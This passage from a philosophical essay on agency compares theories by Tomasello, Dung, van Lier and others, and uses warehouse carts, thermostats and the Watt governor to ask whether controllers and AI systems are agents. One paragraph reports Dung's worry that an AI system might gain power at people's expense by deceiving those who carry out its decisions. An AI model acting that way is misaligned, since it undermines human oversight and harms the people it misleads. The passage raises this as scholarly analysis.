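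- Goal-directed agency has only an action tier. The animal decides whether or not to perform an action, without comparing it with another. Tomasello thinks this kind evolved in the first vertebrates, and he uses lizards as living examples.
- Intentional agency adds an executive tier, which simulates possible actions and their likely results. The animal can then choose one option and hold back the others. Tomasello attributes this kind to the first mammals, with squirrels as the example.
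- Rational agency adds a metacognitive tier that monitors the executive one, so that the animal can reconsider a decision when it gets new information. The first great apes had it, on his account, and chimpanzees are the example.
- Socially shared agency belongs to humans, who pursue goals together and hold each other to norms. Early humans did this with a partner, and later humans did it as whole cultural groups.

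Tomasello thinks children go through similar stages. If an experimenter hides a toy under a cloth, eight-month-old infants quickly pull the cloth away. With two cloths, infants who have found the toy under cloth A and then watch the experimenter put it under cloth B often search under A again. They don't reliably search under B until around 11 months. He thinks this is because one cloth requires only a decision whether to pull, whereas two cloths require a choice between alternatives. He places the metacognitive tier much later, at three to four years.

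Tomasello has to account for an experiment in which six-month-olds tended to reach for whichever of two stuffed animals had behaved more nicely, which looks like a choice between alternatives. He suggests that the infants had already become attracted to the nicer animal and reached for it as soon as they saw it. That explanation may be right, but an infant who could compare two cloths might still search under the wrong one if she forgot where the toy went, so the mistake does not prove that she lacks an executive tier.

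The feedback cart has only an action tier. The route-planning cart has something like an executive tier, since its program predicts the results of both routes and rejects one. The self-monitoring cart also checks how well its route planner has been doing and sometimes stops relying on it, which is roughly the job of a metacognitive tier. Taken literally, Tomasello's scheme gives this cart the same three tiers as a chimpanzee. But the cart's tiers are far more limited, since it compares a few routes by a single number and can reconsider only its predictions of travel time.

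*Agency and Intentionality* (Tomasello, 2025) offers a reply to the objection that a thermostat is only a model of agency, as a model of a bridge is only a model. Tomasello writes that nature builds some organisms to function as feedback control systems, and he identifies these organisms with psychological agents. So he would not accept that something fails to be an agent because it is a controller. It doesn't follow that every machine with the right tiers is an agent, since he set out to explain how animals and children make decisions.

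In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) recommends that researchers who want more human-like AI study how biological agents evolved. According to *Goal-Directed Agency*, an unsigned online summary from You On AI Field Guide, he argues there that current language models respond to prompts but lack goals that they maintain by perceiving the world and acting on it, whereas even a thermostat has such a goal. According to the same summary, he thinks future systems that perceive and act could have such goals. Because the summary is unsigned, it is weak evidence of exactly what he claims, though the remark about thermostats fits his 2024 paper.

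The argument works best against a language model that answers a single question and stops. But engineers can put a language model inside a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results, so the model can continue until it finishes a task. Such a system has a feedback loop, although someone else usually supplies the goal.

### From levels to profiles

Tomasello's kinds of agency form a sequence because each evolved by building on the one before. Engineers can add abilities in any order, so an artificial system may have an ability from a later kind but lack one from an earlier kind. A language model, for example, might discuss the reasons for a decision at length but do nothing until someone sends it a prompt.

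Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a scale from a broad notion of agency to Davidson's narrow one, with further sets of criteria between them. He argues that the narrow notion excludes all present AI systems and the broad one includes all of them, so neither distinguishes a robotic vacuum cleaner from a more capable robot. He uses Barandiaran and colleagues' definition as the broad notion and says that any AI system meets their requirement for norms because engineers program it to fulfil a goal. Barandiaran and colleagues would reject this, since they require norms that come from the system's own organisation. But Longin's point still holds for Russell and Norvig's definition, which includes almost everything with a sensor and a motor.

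Longin suggests a minimal theory of mind as a criterion for the middle of the scale. This is the ability to keep track of what others have encountered, and where, without representing their beliefs as such. For example, a warehouse robot with this ability could predict that a worker will look for a box where he last saw it, even though someone has since moved it.

Dung replaces the scale with five dimensions. A system's agency profile consists of its position on each:

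- Goal-directedness is seeking certain states in many kinds of situation and maintaining them despite disturbances. A high level requires choosing actions by the value of their outcomes and not by habit.
- Autonomy is being able to start acting without someone's prompting. A high level also requires relying more on learning and less on built-in knowledge.
- Efficacy is affecting the world without someone else's help.
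- Planning is making decisions that depend on one another over time. Dung counts it only if the system has learned which steps are useful for reaching its goals.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons, which may require being able to reflect on them.

Even in people, one dimension of agency can be high while another is low. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, can still plan and reflect, but she has very little efficacy. Dung says her agency is diminished in this one respect but she is still an agent.

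For Dung, one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 3, the route-planning cart scores 3 for efficacy and 0 for planning, because its programmer supplied its map and planning method. A program that has learned to play chess scores 1 for efficacy, because it affects only the game, and 3 for planning. Neither has more agency overall. Adding up the scores would produce a ranking, but it would depend on how much each dimension counted. The cart would rank higher, by 6 to 5, if efficacy counted double, but the chess program would rank higher, by 7 to 3, if planning did.

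Dung gives goal-directedness a special place among the five, concluding that a system without even a minimal degree of it is not an agent, whatever else it can do. For example, a robot that selects its movements at random might start without prompting and move things around, but its movements would serve no purpose.

### The carts on seven capacities

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton give a longer list. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, describe seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees. They don't provide a scoring system. If 0 means that a capacity is absent, 1 that the cart has it in a slight or narrow form, and 2 that the cart clearly has it, the five versions of the warehouse cart might score as follows:

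| | Scripted | Feedback | Self-tuning | Route-planning | Self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation of surroundings, own state and options | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Goal-directedness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Expectation: giving possible behaviours expected values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Planning and self-monitoring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
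| Learning from differences between expectation and result | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Autonomy: using the other six without outside control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Some of these scores are debatable. Chai and Railton allow a system to select its behaviour by criteria other than expected value, so the feedback cart, which calculates how hard to push, might deserve a 1 for decision-making. The self-monitoring cart's 2 for autonomy also combines two opposite changes. This cart is more independent than the route-planning cart because it recharges without help, but less independent because it sometimes asks a person to choose the route.

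The largest change is between the self-tuning cart and the route-planning cart, where two capacities go from 0 to 2. Several rows describe parts of the executive loop, so a cart that gains the loop is bound to score higher in all of them. This limits how much the change supports the view that the loop is sufficient for agency. An enactivist would add a row for making and repairing one's own parts, and every cart would score 0 in it. The scores can't establish which rows belong in the table, or whether any score is high enough to make a cart an agent.

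Chai and Railton call these capacities a functional kind because together they let a system pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. The larva of a sponge has only a precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds somewhere on a reef to attach itself. A robotic vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room by wandering around it, check the floor for dust from time to time, and turn itself on or off accordingly. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either of them "some title to being an agent", provided we keep their limitations in mind.

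They contrast the vacuum cleaner with a speck of dust in a draught, which might move around the room in the same pattern. The best explanation of the vacuum cleaner's movements is that it uses information and its own resources to accomplish a task, while the speck goes wherever the air takes it. This is a good reason to distinguish the two, but it doesn't answer the deflationist. The difference could be that the vacuum cleaner is a controller, which would leave open whether a controller of this kind acts.

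Chai and Railton also think a low level of agency helps to explain how higher levels developed. When a system acts on an expectation, it also tests it, because the result may be different. Even a simple agent can therefore learn from what it does and become better at solving problems. They cite AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers reported that it played better as they removed human input. People still gave it its goal, as they do for most current AI agents. Chai and Railton regard this as a limit on present systems but don't think it disqualifies them from being agents. They list self-reflection, emotion, joint planning and regulating oneself by norms among the capacities needed for more sophisticated agency. Adding these would bring the profile closer to what the other views require.

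### A threshold for agency

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, defend a threshold. They are answering the philosophers John Symons and Syed Abumusab, who argued that studying dimensions and degrees of agency tells us more about language models than asking whether they cross a line. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil agree that many traditional thresholds are too high, because philosophers modelled them on adult humans and so excluded most animals. But they think a system with some agent-like qualities differs in kind from an agent, and that the difference affects how we should treat it. We rely on machines and keep fail-safes in place. We can trust agents like ourselves, because we expect them to understand why something is wrong.

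For them, an agent is a system that things can be *up to*. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off a table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent at a given moment depends on three factors:

- its accessible history, which is what it has learned and done as an individual;
- its adaptive repertoire, which is the set of ways in which it can act, and which it can extend;
- its external environment.

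These factors influence the agent's actions and goals, which in turn change the factors. An agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing those that its designer or nature gave it. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack open food with a stone may start trying to crack open other things.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply this test to two systems built on language models. One is Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues described in 2023. It can search the web, read documentation, write programs and control laboratory equipment. When asked for a chemical reaction, it can plan and carry out the experiment. But its repertoire is four fixed modules, and it returns to its initial state after each experiment, so it has no lasting history. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil consider it more like a tool than an agent.

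The other system is a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Its characters store what happens to them, retrieve relevant memories and make plans. After an experimenter prompted one character to hold a Valentine's party, she invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters fit the model inside the simulation, though Park and colleagues deny that the characters have genuine agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest that a system should count as a potential agent if it had the characters' memory and Coscientist's access to the real world, and could extend its repertoire. They expected that someone might soon build one.

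None of the carts is an agent by this test. The self-monitoring cart scores 2 in every row of the table and has a useful history, but it fails because it can't extend its repertoire and never forms a new goal. A bacterium probably fails too, because van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think single-celled organisms respond as their kind does rather than according to individual experience.

But the ingredients of the threshold also come in degrees. Suppose engineers let Coscientist remember its last experiment, then its last ten, then its last thousand. Its history grows each time, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil do not say how much is enough. It is also unclear what counts as a new goal. They give the example of octopuses that learn to hunt with certain fish and may then set out to find the fish. Finding the fish is a new goal in one sense, but the octopus still wants to catch prey. If a cart learned that pallets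 often block an aisle in the morning and began going there early to clear them, it too would be pursuing an old goal in a new way. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would have to accept that the cart meets this part of the test or explain how the octopus's case differs.

### When someone needs a yes or no

The main objection to profiles is that they leave open whether something is an agent when a decision depends on the answer. If the self-monitoring cart runs over a worker's foot, a court has to decide who is liable. If anyone proposed blaming the cart itself, the court would have to accept or reject the proposal, and could not just report that the cart scored 2 for planning. Likewise, someone who wonders whether switching a machine off for good would wrong it still has to decide whether to do so.

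The best reply is that a yes-or-no decision can rest on something that comes in degrees. Children mature gradually, yet many countries set definite ages for driving, voting and criminal responsibility. These ages differ because driving, for example, requires different abilities from voting. Thresholds for agency might likewise depend on what we want to decide.

Dung's discussion of ethics suggests how different aspects of agency could matter to different moral questions. One is whether a being has moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. The dominant view bases moral status on the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, but some philosophers think a form of agency could be enough. If they are right, Dung thinks this form of agency would have to include minimal goal-directedness, since a system that prefers nothing has no interests based on agency. Minimal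 goal-directedness would not be sufficient, because the system's interests might not matter to it in the right way, but reflectively endorsing them might make the difference. Another question is whether killing the being is wrong, and planning could be relevant to this because death frustrates long-term goals.

Dung thinks that autonomy, efficacy and planning, along with minimal goal-directedness, matter most to whether an AI system might gain power at people's expense. If a system needs people to carry out its decisions, they can stop helping when they notice it working against them. But the system might deceive them, or some people might use it to harm others. Dung doesn't know whether the ability to reflect would make such a system safer or more dangerous. Those who think responsibility requires reflection would consider that ability essential for blame.

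For some purposes, agency may not matter. The scripted cart scores 0 throughout the table, but it still needs an emergency stop, because it can drive 300 kg into someone.

This reply weakens van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's argument from trust. People trust a ten-year-old to feed a cat but not to drive a car, so trust can also vary with the task and the abilities of whoever is trusted. We treat agents differently from tools, which shows that we have to draw lines, but not that every difference in treatment begins at the same one.

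However, someone still has to justify each threshold. A profile can record that a cart plans well and cannot reflect, but whether the cart is blameworthy depends on which of these abilities matters for blame. The reply therefore divides the original dispute into several smaller ones. This helps when people were answering different questions, as they may be if one is asking about responsibility and another about whether failure can be bad for a system. It helps less with the disagreement between Barandiaran and colleagues and Davoody Beni, because they are all trying to say what agency itself is.

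Dung leaves open whether his dimensions describe the real nature of agency or are only a useful way of comparing systems. If they are only useful, there may be no further fact about whether the feedback cart is an agent once we know its profile. If they describe something real, it matters where the lowest threshold for agency lies. Dung also sets a threshold, since he denies that a system without minimal goal-directedness is an agent, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that there are different types of agent above theirs. They disagree about where the threshold lies. The feedback cart seems to be above Dung's, because it returns to its set speed after a disturbance, while even the self-monitoring cart is below van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's.

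## Whether the model and the goals are in the system or in the observer's description

Dung asks whether his dimensions describe something real or are only useful for comparing systems. The same question arises for models and goals. An engineer can predict where a ball will come to rest in a valley by assuming that it is looking for the lowest point. The prediction is right, but the ball has no goal and no map of the valley. These exist only in the engineer's description, and perhaps the same is true of the route-planning cart's goal and map.

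Adlam and colleagues require an agent to have a world model, and Davoody Beni makes modelling the outcomes of one's actions the essence of agency. But if an observer can describe every successful controller as modelling its surroundings, having a model can't separate agents from controllers. People who think the executive loop is enough therefore need to identify a sense in which the cart has a model and a thermostat doesn't.

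### The Watt governor

In the eighteenth century, James Watt's centrifugal governor kept steam engines running at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls fall and the valve opens.

At a steady speed, the angle *θ* between each arm and the spindle satisfies

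cos *θ* = *g*/(*lω*²)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arm and *ω* is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44° at 50 revolutions a minute, 60° at 60 and 69° at 70.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor in 1995 to argue that a system can regulate something without representing it, and that minds might work in a similar way. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains that he contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the speed of the flywheel, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps, because the arms, valve and engine all affect one another continuously. Van Gelder also denied that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. One of his reasons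 was that the arms take time to respond to a change, so their angle corresponds exactly to the speed only when the engine is running steadily.

William Bechtel disagreed. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, he says that one function of a representation is to stand in for something outside the system, and he thought the angle of the arms does this for the engine's speed. Holding the arms up by hand supports his view, because the valve then closes as it would if the engine were running too fast. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* suggests that people resist this conclusion mainly because the parts of the governor push and pull on one another. But an electronic governor also works by physical forces, so this is a weak reason to treat the two differently.

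*Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) describes the governor using active inference, a theory in which perception and action both reduce the difference between predicted and actual sensations. In the paper's equations, the governor has a model of the steam engine and moves the valve to reduce its prediction error. The paper treats this model as an observer's description, not as a picture of the engine inside the governor. If such a description fits an iron linkage, showing that it also fits a brain or a robot is little evidence that the brain or robot makes predictions.

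*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes being a model from having one. To an outside observer, the governor is a model of its surroundings. A brain has a model if it uses one to draw conclusions from its sensations. Having a model may matter for imagination, thinking about what might have been, and voluntary action.

This distinction helps the executive-loop view. Even if Bechtel is right, the arms represent only the engine's current speed. No part of the governor could be used to work out what would happen if the valve were half closed instead, so the governor lacks the kind of world model that forward search requires.

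### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their theorem has been influential, but it proves less than they claimed.

In their setting, a system is in one of several states, the regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The best regulator gives the outcomes the lowest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Suppose the outdoor temperature is 5, 15 or 25°C, and a heating and cooling unit responds by adding 15, adding 5 or subtracting 5. The indoor temperature is then always 20°C, so the entropy is zero.

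Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in different ways. If the responses lead to different outcomes, always choosing the one that leads to the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so this regulator isn't among the best. If they lead to the same outcome, varying them is an unnecessary complication. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one response to each state. Conant and Ashby treated this mapping from states to responses as a model of the system.

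The proof assumes that the regulator can respond to the complete state of the system, with nothing hidden from it. It also leaves several gaps between the theorem and the famous claim:

- It doesn't cover every good regulator, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out. A unit with two identical heaters could toss a coin to decide which to use. It would regulate perfectly without having a single response to each state.
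- Low entropy is not the same as success. A unit that always made the room 35°C would do as well as one that always made it 20°C.
- The mapping may be the same for every state, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, observe. If good insulation keeps the room at 20°C in any weather, the simplest regulator always does nothing, and this would count as its model of the weather.

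Even when the responses vary, the mapping only contains what to do in each state, so nobody could use it to find out what a different response would have led to. It is like the table of moves that critics raise as an objection to the executive-loop view, and someone who denies that a table is an agent will also deny that this mapping is a world model.

### Beliefs that an observer can ascribe

Virgo and colleagues replace this theorem with one about beliefs. In their version, at each time step the regulator acts according to its present state, its surroundings change and produce a sensor reading, and the reading changes the regulator's state. An observer decides which combined states of the regulator and its surroundings count as good. The regulator succeeds if there is some collection *R* of good combined states such that the combined state, once in *R*, never leaves it.

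For example, suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when its heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when the heater is off. A thermostat turns the heater off at 21°C and on at 19°C, and otherwise leaves it alone. Starting at 20°C with the heater on, the room warms to 21°C and the heater goes off. The room then cools through 20°C to 19°C, the heater comes on, and the cycle repeats. *R* contains the four combinations in this cycle: on at 19°C, on at 20°C, off at 21°C and off at 20°C.

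The observer can now ascribe a belief to each state *x* of the thermostat, namely the set of room temperatures *y* that occur with it:

*ψ*(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}

When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20°C. When it is off, the belief is 20 or 21°C. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thinks the room is at 19 or 20°C and knows that the heater is on will expect 20 or 21°C a minute later. If the sensor then reads 21, the room must be at 21°C. The thermostat switches to "off", and its new belief, 20 or 21°C, is true but less precise than it could be. Virgo and colleagues allow for this kind of forgetting.

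They prove that an observer can do this for any successful regulator. The theorem assumes that the regulator and its surroundings change without randomness, but it doesn't require the regulator to sense everything about its surroundings. It also covers systems that regulate themselves, so an observer can interpret an animal that keeps its body temperature steady as having beliefs about the outside world.

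However, the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open, so the theorem applies to it. Since it has only one state, an observer can ascribe just one permanent belief to it, that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. Virgo and colleagues don't think anyone needs to take this belief seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who rules out suspects as she finds clues, and whose beliefs depend in a complicated way on what happens around her. Most systems fall in between. Virgo and colleagues think there is more to say about this difference, but they don't provide a measure of it.

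They also emphasise that the beliefs belong partly to the observer, who has to choose where the system ends, what it is trying to do and how it does it. Someone who only cares whether the pipes freeze might count every temperature above zero as good, and ascribe vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat. But whether a description fits is a fact about the thermostat. If an electrician wires it backwards, so that the heater comes on when the room is hot, the temperature runs away and there is no suitable *R* between 19 and 21°C.

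So having a model in this sense doesn't distinguish agents from controllers. It also gives engineers no reason to start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice to do so because a regulator's model may be as trivial as the doorstop's.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues set out to prove the stronger claim that sufficiently capable agents must have learned how their environment really works. They had in mind the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations.

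According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and people use it for both video generators and programs that predict the effects of actions. Richens and colleagues define it precisely as a set of estimates, accurate to within some limit, of the probabilities *P*ₛₛ′(*a*) that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

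Their environment has a finite number of states, at least two possible actions and fixed probabilities of moving between states. The agent can get from any state to any other and can observe the whole state. An agent is anything that takes in a goal and the history so far and outputs an action, without randomness, and they assume nothing about what is inside it. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

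They prove that anyone who has the agent's policy can work out an estimate *P̂* of each probability *P* such that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose the true probability is 0.8. If the agent achieves goals of depth 101 as often as possible, the error is at most 0.057. If it achieves them only half as often as possible, the limit rises to 0.08. For goals of depth 10,001 achieved half as often as possible, the limit is 0.008. An agent can therefore fail often and still reveal an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

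The proof uses either-or goals. For example, a warehouse robot might call a lift that comes 70 percent of the time. A researcher lets the robot choose between two goals. One is to press a red button and then have the lift come at most *k* times in ten calls. The other is to press a blue button and then have the lift come more than *k* times. The robot must make all ten calls and can't influence the result, so it does best to choose the goal that is more likely to be met.

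The researcher starts with *k* at 0 and raises it. When *k* is 6, the lift has a 65 percent chance of coming more than six times, so the robot presses blue. When *k* is 7, the lift has a 62 percent chance of coming at most seven times, so the robot presses red. The switch at 7 out of 10 suggests a probability of about 0.7. The researcher learns this from the first button alone, without looking inside the robot or waiting for the lift. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would be rougher. More calls would make it more precise.

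This does not hold for agents with only immediate goals. Suppose the robot only has to make the lift come at the next step, and can call it by radio or by pressing a button. It should use the radio if the radio works 90 percent of the time and the button 20 percent, but also if the figures are 30 and 20, so it only needs to be right about which method is better. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind put no limit on any single probability, because if every action had the same effects, every choice would be equally good, whatever the probabilities were.

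Another reason the theorem doesn't apply to a thermostat is that a thermostat pursues one goal, and nobody can give it a series of others to choose between. The same is true of a model-reference controller, which only has to make a process follow its reference model. The theorem is about *general* agents, so it doesn't apply to controllers just because they work well.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, so the method seems to work more widely than the proof guarantees. The researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore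 shows that the method can recover such a model from behaviour alone, but not that agents acquire a model when they weren't built to learn one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information for a model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had already proved a similar result for changes in the environment rather than in the goal. An agent that performs well under a large set of such changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. This is closer to adaptive control, but a controller that only copes with changes in the friction of a joint may not need such a model, because the result requires a large set of changes.

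### Whether the system uses the model

A researcher might extract a model from a robot that never uses one. Similarly, someone who knew how fast the trains ran could work out from a railway timetable how far apart the stations are, but a clerk who reads out the departure times doesn't use those distances and may not know them.

A table could list the right button for every either-or goal about the lift. A researcher who tested the table would see the same choices, and derive the same estimate of 0.7, as one who tested a robot that had calculated its choices. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model. The theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with that model, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. It is a serious problem for Brooks's hope of avoiding learning how the world behaves, but it doesn't show that general agents run the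 executive loop.

Someone can test whether a system uses a model by changing the model and checking whether the system's behaviour changes. The route-planning cart's map contains a ramp 15 metres long. If an engineer changes this to 60 metres, the program will predict that the empty cart needs 42.5 seconds for the direct route, and the cart will take the flat one. The real ramp hasn't changed, so the cart's choice must depend on the stored length. Similarly, researchers look for a pattern inside a neural network that corresponds to some feature of the world, alter it, and check whether the network behaves as if the world had changed.

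Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence can be circular. They argue that expecting a network to respond sensibly to an altered pattern almost assumes that it has a causal model. But researchers can test whether the network responds sensibly instead of assuming that it will. If altering one pattern changes many different choices in just the way that a longer ramp would, the result is hard to explain without a model.

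The test has to target stored predictions about the results of different actions. Holding up the arms of Watt's governor changes the valve, so the governor passes a test for representing its present speed, but it stores no such predictions. Changing the self-tuning cart's estimate of its mass changes how hard it pushes, but the cart never uses the estimate to compare one push with another. Only the carts that plan routes predict the results of alternatives and use those predictions to choose between them. The executive-loop view needs this sense of "having a model". Of the systems discussed so far, it excludes thermostats and governors, and it doesn't depend on whether an observer finds the description useful.

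### Useful descriptions

Some people deny that agency depends on what is inside a system. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we calculate from its materials and the forces on it. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its designer intended. From the intentional stance, we assume it has certain beliefs and desires and ask what it would be rational for it to do. Dennett thinks we should treat something as an agent if the intentional stance is the most useful of the three. He doesn't think this makes agency an illusion, because the patterns we find by taking the intentional stance are real.

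The design stance is enough for a thermostat. Anyone who knows the two switching temperatures can predict everything it does, and gains nothing by adding that it wants the room to be warm. The intentional stance is slightly more useful for a controller that follows the MIT rule. Someone who says that it "wants" an output of 1 can predict where the gain will settle without calculating each step, though the engineer predicted where the ball would stop in the same way. The intentional stance helps much more with a planner. If a pallet blocks the ramp, anyone with a floor plan and the cart's destination can predict its new route in a few seconds. Predicting the route from the design stance would require working through the program's search.

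But how useful a stance is depends on who is using it. An engineer with a copy of the cart's program could run it and get the answer immediately. If agency were just a matter of how useful the stance is, the cart would be less of an agent to her than to everyone else in the warehouse.

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGill and Shane Legg tried to make the comparison more precise in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a *device* by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the function that its behaviour optimises. An observer starts with a probability that the system is a device and a probability that it is an agent, then updates both by Bayes' rule while observing its behaviour.

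Suppose an observer watches a cart choose between two routes in each of ten new layouts. The agent hypothesis gives the quicker route a probability of 0.95 each time, while a device hypothesis with no rule for new layouts gives it 0.5. If the cart takes the quicker route every time, the evidence favours the agent hypothesis by (0.95/0.5)¹⁰, or about 600 to 1. For a thermostat, "on at 19, off at 21" predicts its behaviour just as well as "keeps the room near 20", so the conclusion depends on which hypothesis the observer thought more likely at the start. If simpler descriptions get higher starting probabilities, the observer should favour the short mapping from temperature to action. An adaptive controller is harder to classify. A fixed mapping describes it poorly because its responses change over time, but a device that includes the rule for changing them may describe it very well. The result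 therefore depends on which devices the observer considered.

This method uses only behaviour, so it can't distinguish a planner from a table that gives the same answers. It can show which description works better, but not whether the system runs the executive loop.

### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues propose a causal test for agency. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They represent this in a diagram that includes both ordinary variables, such as an action and its result, and the mechanisms that determine them. If changing the mechanism that links an action to its result also changes the policy, the system may be an agent.

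The backwards-wired thermostat fails this test. When the room is cold, it responds as it always has, even though this now makes the room colder. The MIT rule passes only in some cases. If the process starts multiplying its input by 4 instead of 2, the rule moves the gain from 0.5 to 0.25 and the output returns to 1. If the process starts multiplying by −2, the rule diverges, whereas a dual controller could discover the sign change by experimenting.

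The route-planning cart passes if the change reaches its model. It will choose a different route if it detects that an aisle is closed, or if someone corrects its map. But if the company resurfaces the ramp so that full carts can climb it quickly, the cart will keep predicting a slow trip and never detect the improvement. The result therefore depends on whether we ask what the cart would do if the world were different, or what it would do if its model reflected the difference.

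Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on what the diagram includes. An engineer who knew that the heater had become a cooler would have designed a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its engineer together pass the test. A program that learned by reinforcement and then stopped learning fails by itself, but passes if we include its training. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds agents only relative to a choice of variables.

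### Beliefs, preferences and empowerment

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require three things of an agent. It must act on its own beliefs and desires, its actions must follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and an observer must be able to explain its actions by tracing them to its beliefs and desires. In their model, beliefs are probabilities for hidden states of the world, and desires are probabilities that favour certain observations. The agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy, which depends on both what the agent prefers and what it could learn.

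Baltieri and colleagues could give the governor an active-inference description too, so having such a description can't be enough to meet the three criteria. The beliefs and preferences have to be in the system. A thermostat stores a preferred temperature but has no predictions to combine with it. A model-reference controller stores a preferred response and adjusts itself when the actual response differs, but it doesn't compare predictions either. The route-planning cart stores a destination, a map and a predicted time for each route, and anyone who reads its program can trace its choice to them. It comes closest to meeting the criteria, although it doesn't represent uncertainty or choose routes to learn from them.

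Wilson and colleagues also measure degrees of agency by *empowerment*, the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what the agent will observe next. If each action leads to a distinct observation, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions.

Their example is a maze with three actions. Going left or right leads to cheese or an electric shock, and the agent then stays there and keeps getting the same outcome. Going to a cue reveals which side has the cheese. At first, left and right offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent effectively has two options and its empowerment is 1 bit. If it goes left or right immediately, its later actions make no difference and its empowerment falls to 0. If it visits the cue first, all three actions have different predictable results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585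 bits. Wilson and colleagues call these three situations intermediate, zero and high agency.

Empowerment seems to measure the agent's situation more than its agency. The same program goes from intermediate to high agency by visiting the cue, and drops to zero when it reaches the cheese. An outside observer could also calculate 1 bit of empowerment for a thermostat, if having the heater on or off always leads to different readings. A controller with 16 distinguishable settings would have 4 bits, more than the agent in the maze ever has. Wilson and colleagues can exclude these cases because their version of empowerment depends on what the agent itself expects. But then the expectations exclude the thermostat, and the number of bits adds little.

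Empowerment also depends on how the observer describes the maze. In a standard version with 24 possible observations, which combine position, reward and cue, every action already leads to different observations at the start, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues point this out and suggest counting only observations the agent has preferences about. They also note that if one takes account of what the agent would actually choose, an agent that loves cheese always has an empowerment of 0, since there is only ever one option it would take.

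### Whether every verdict depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no test could avoid such choices. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, which they divide into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach it. In their view, checking any of these conditions requires a commitment that the system itself doesn't settle. They call the four commitments together a reference frame.

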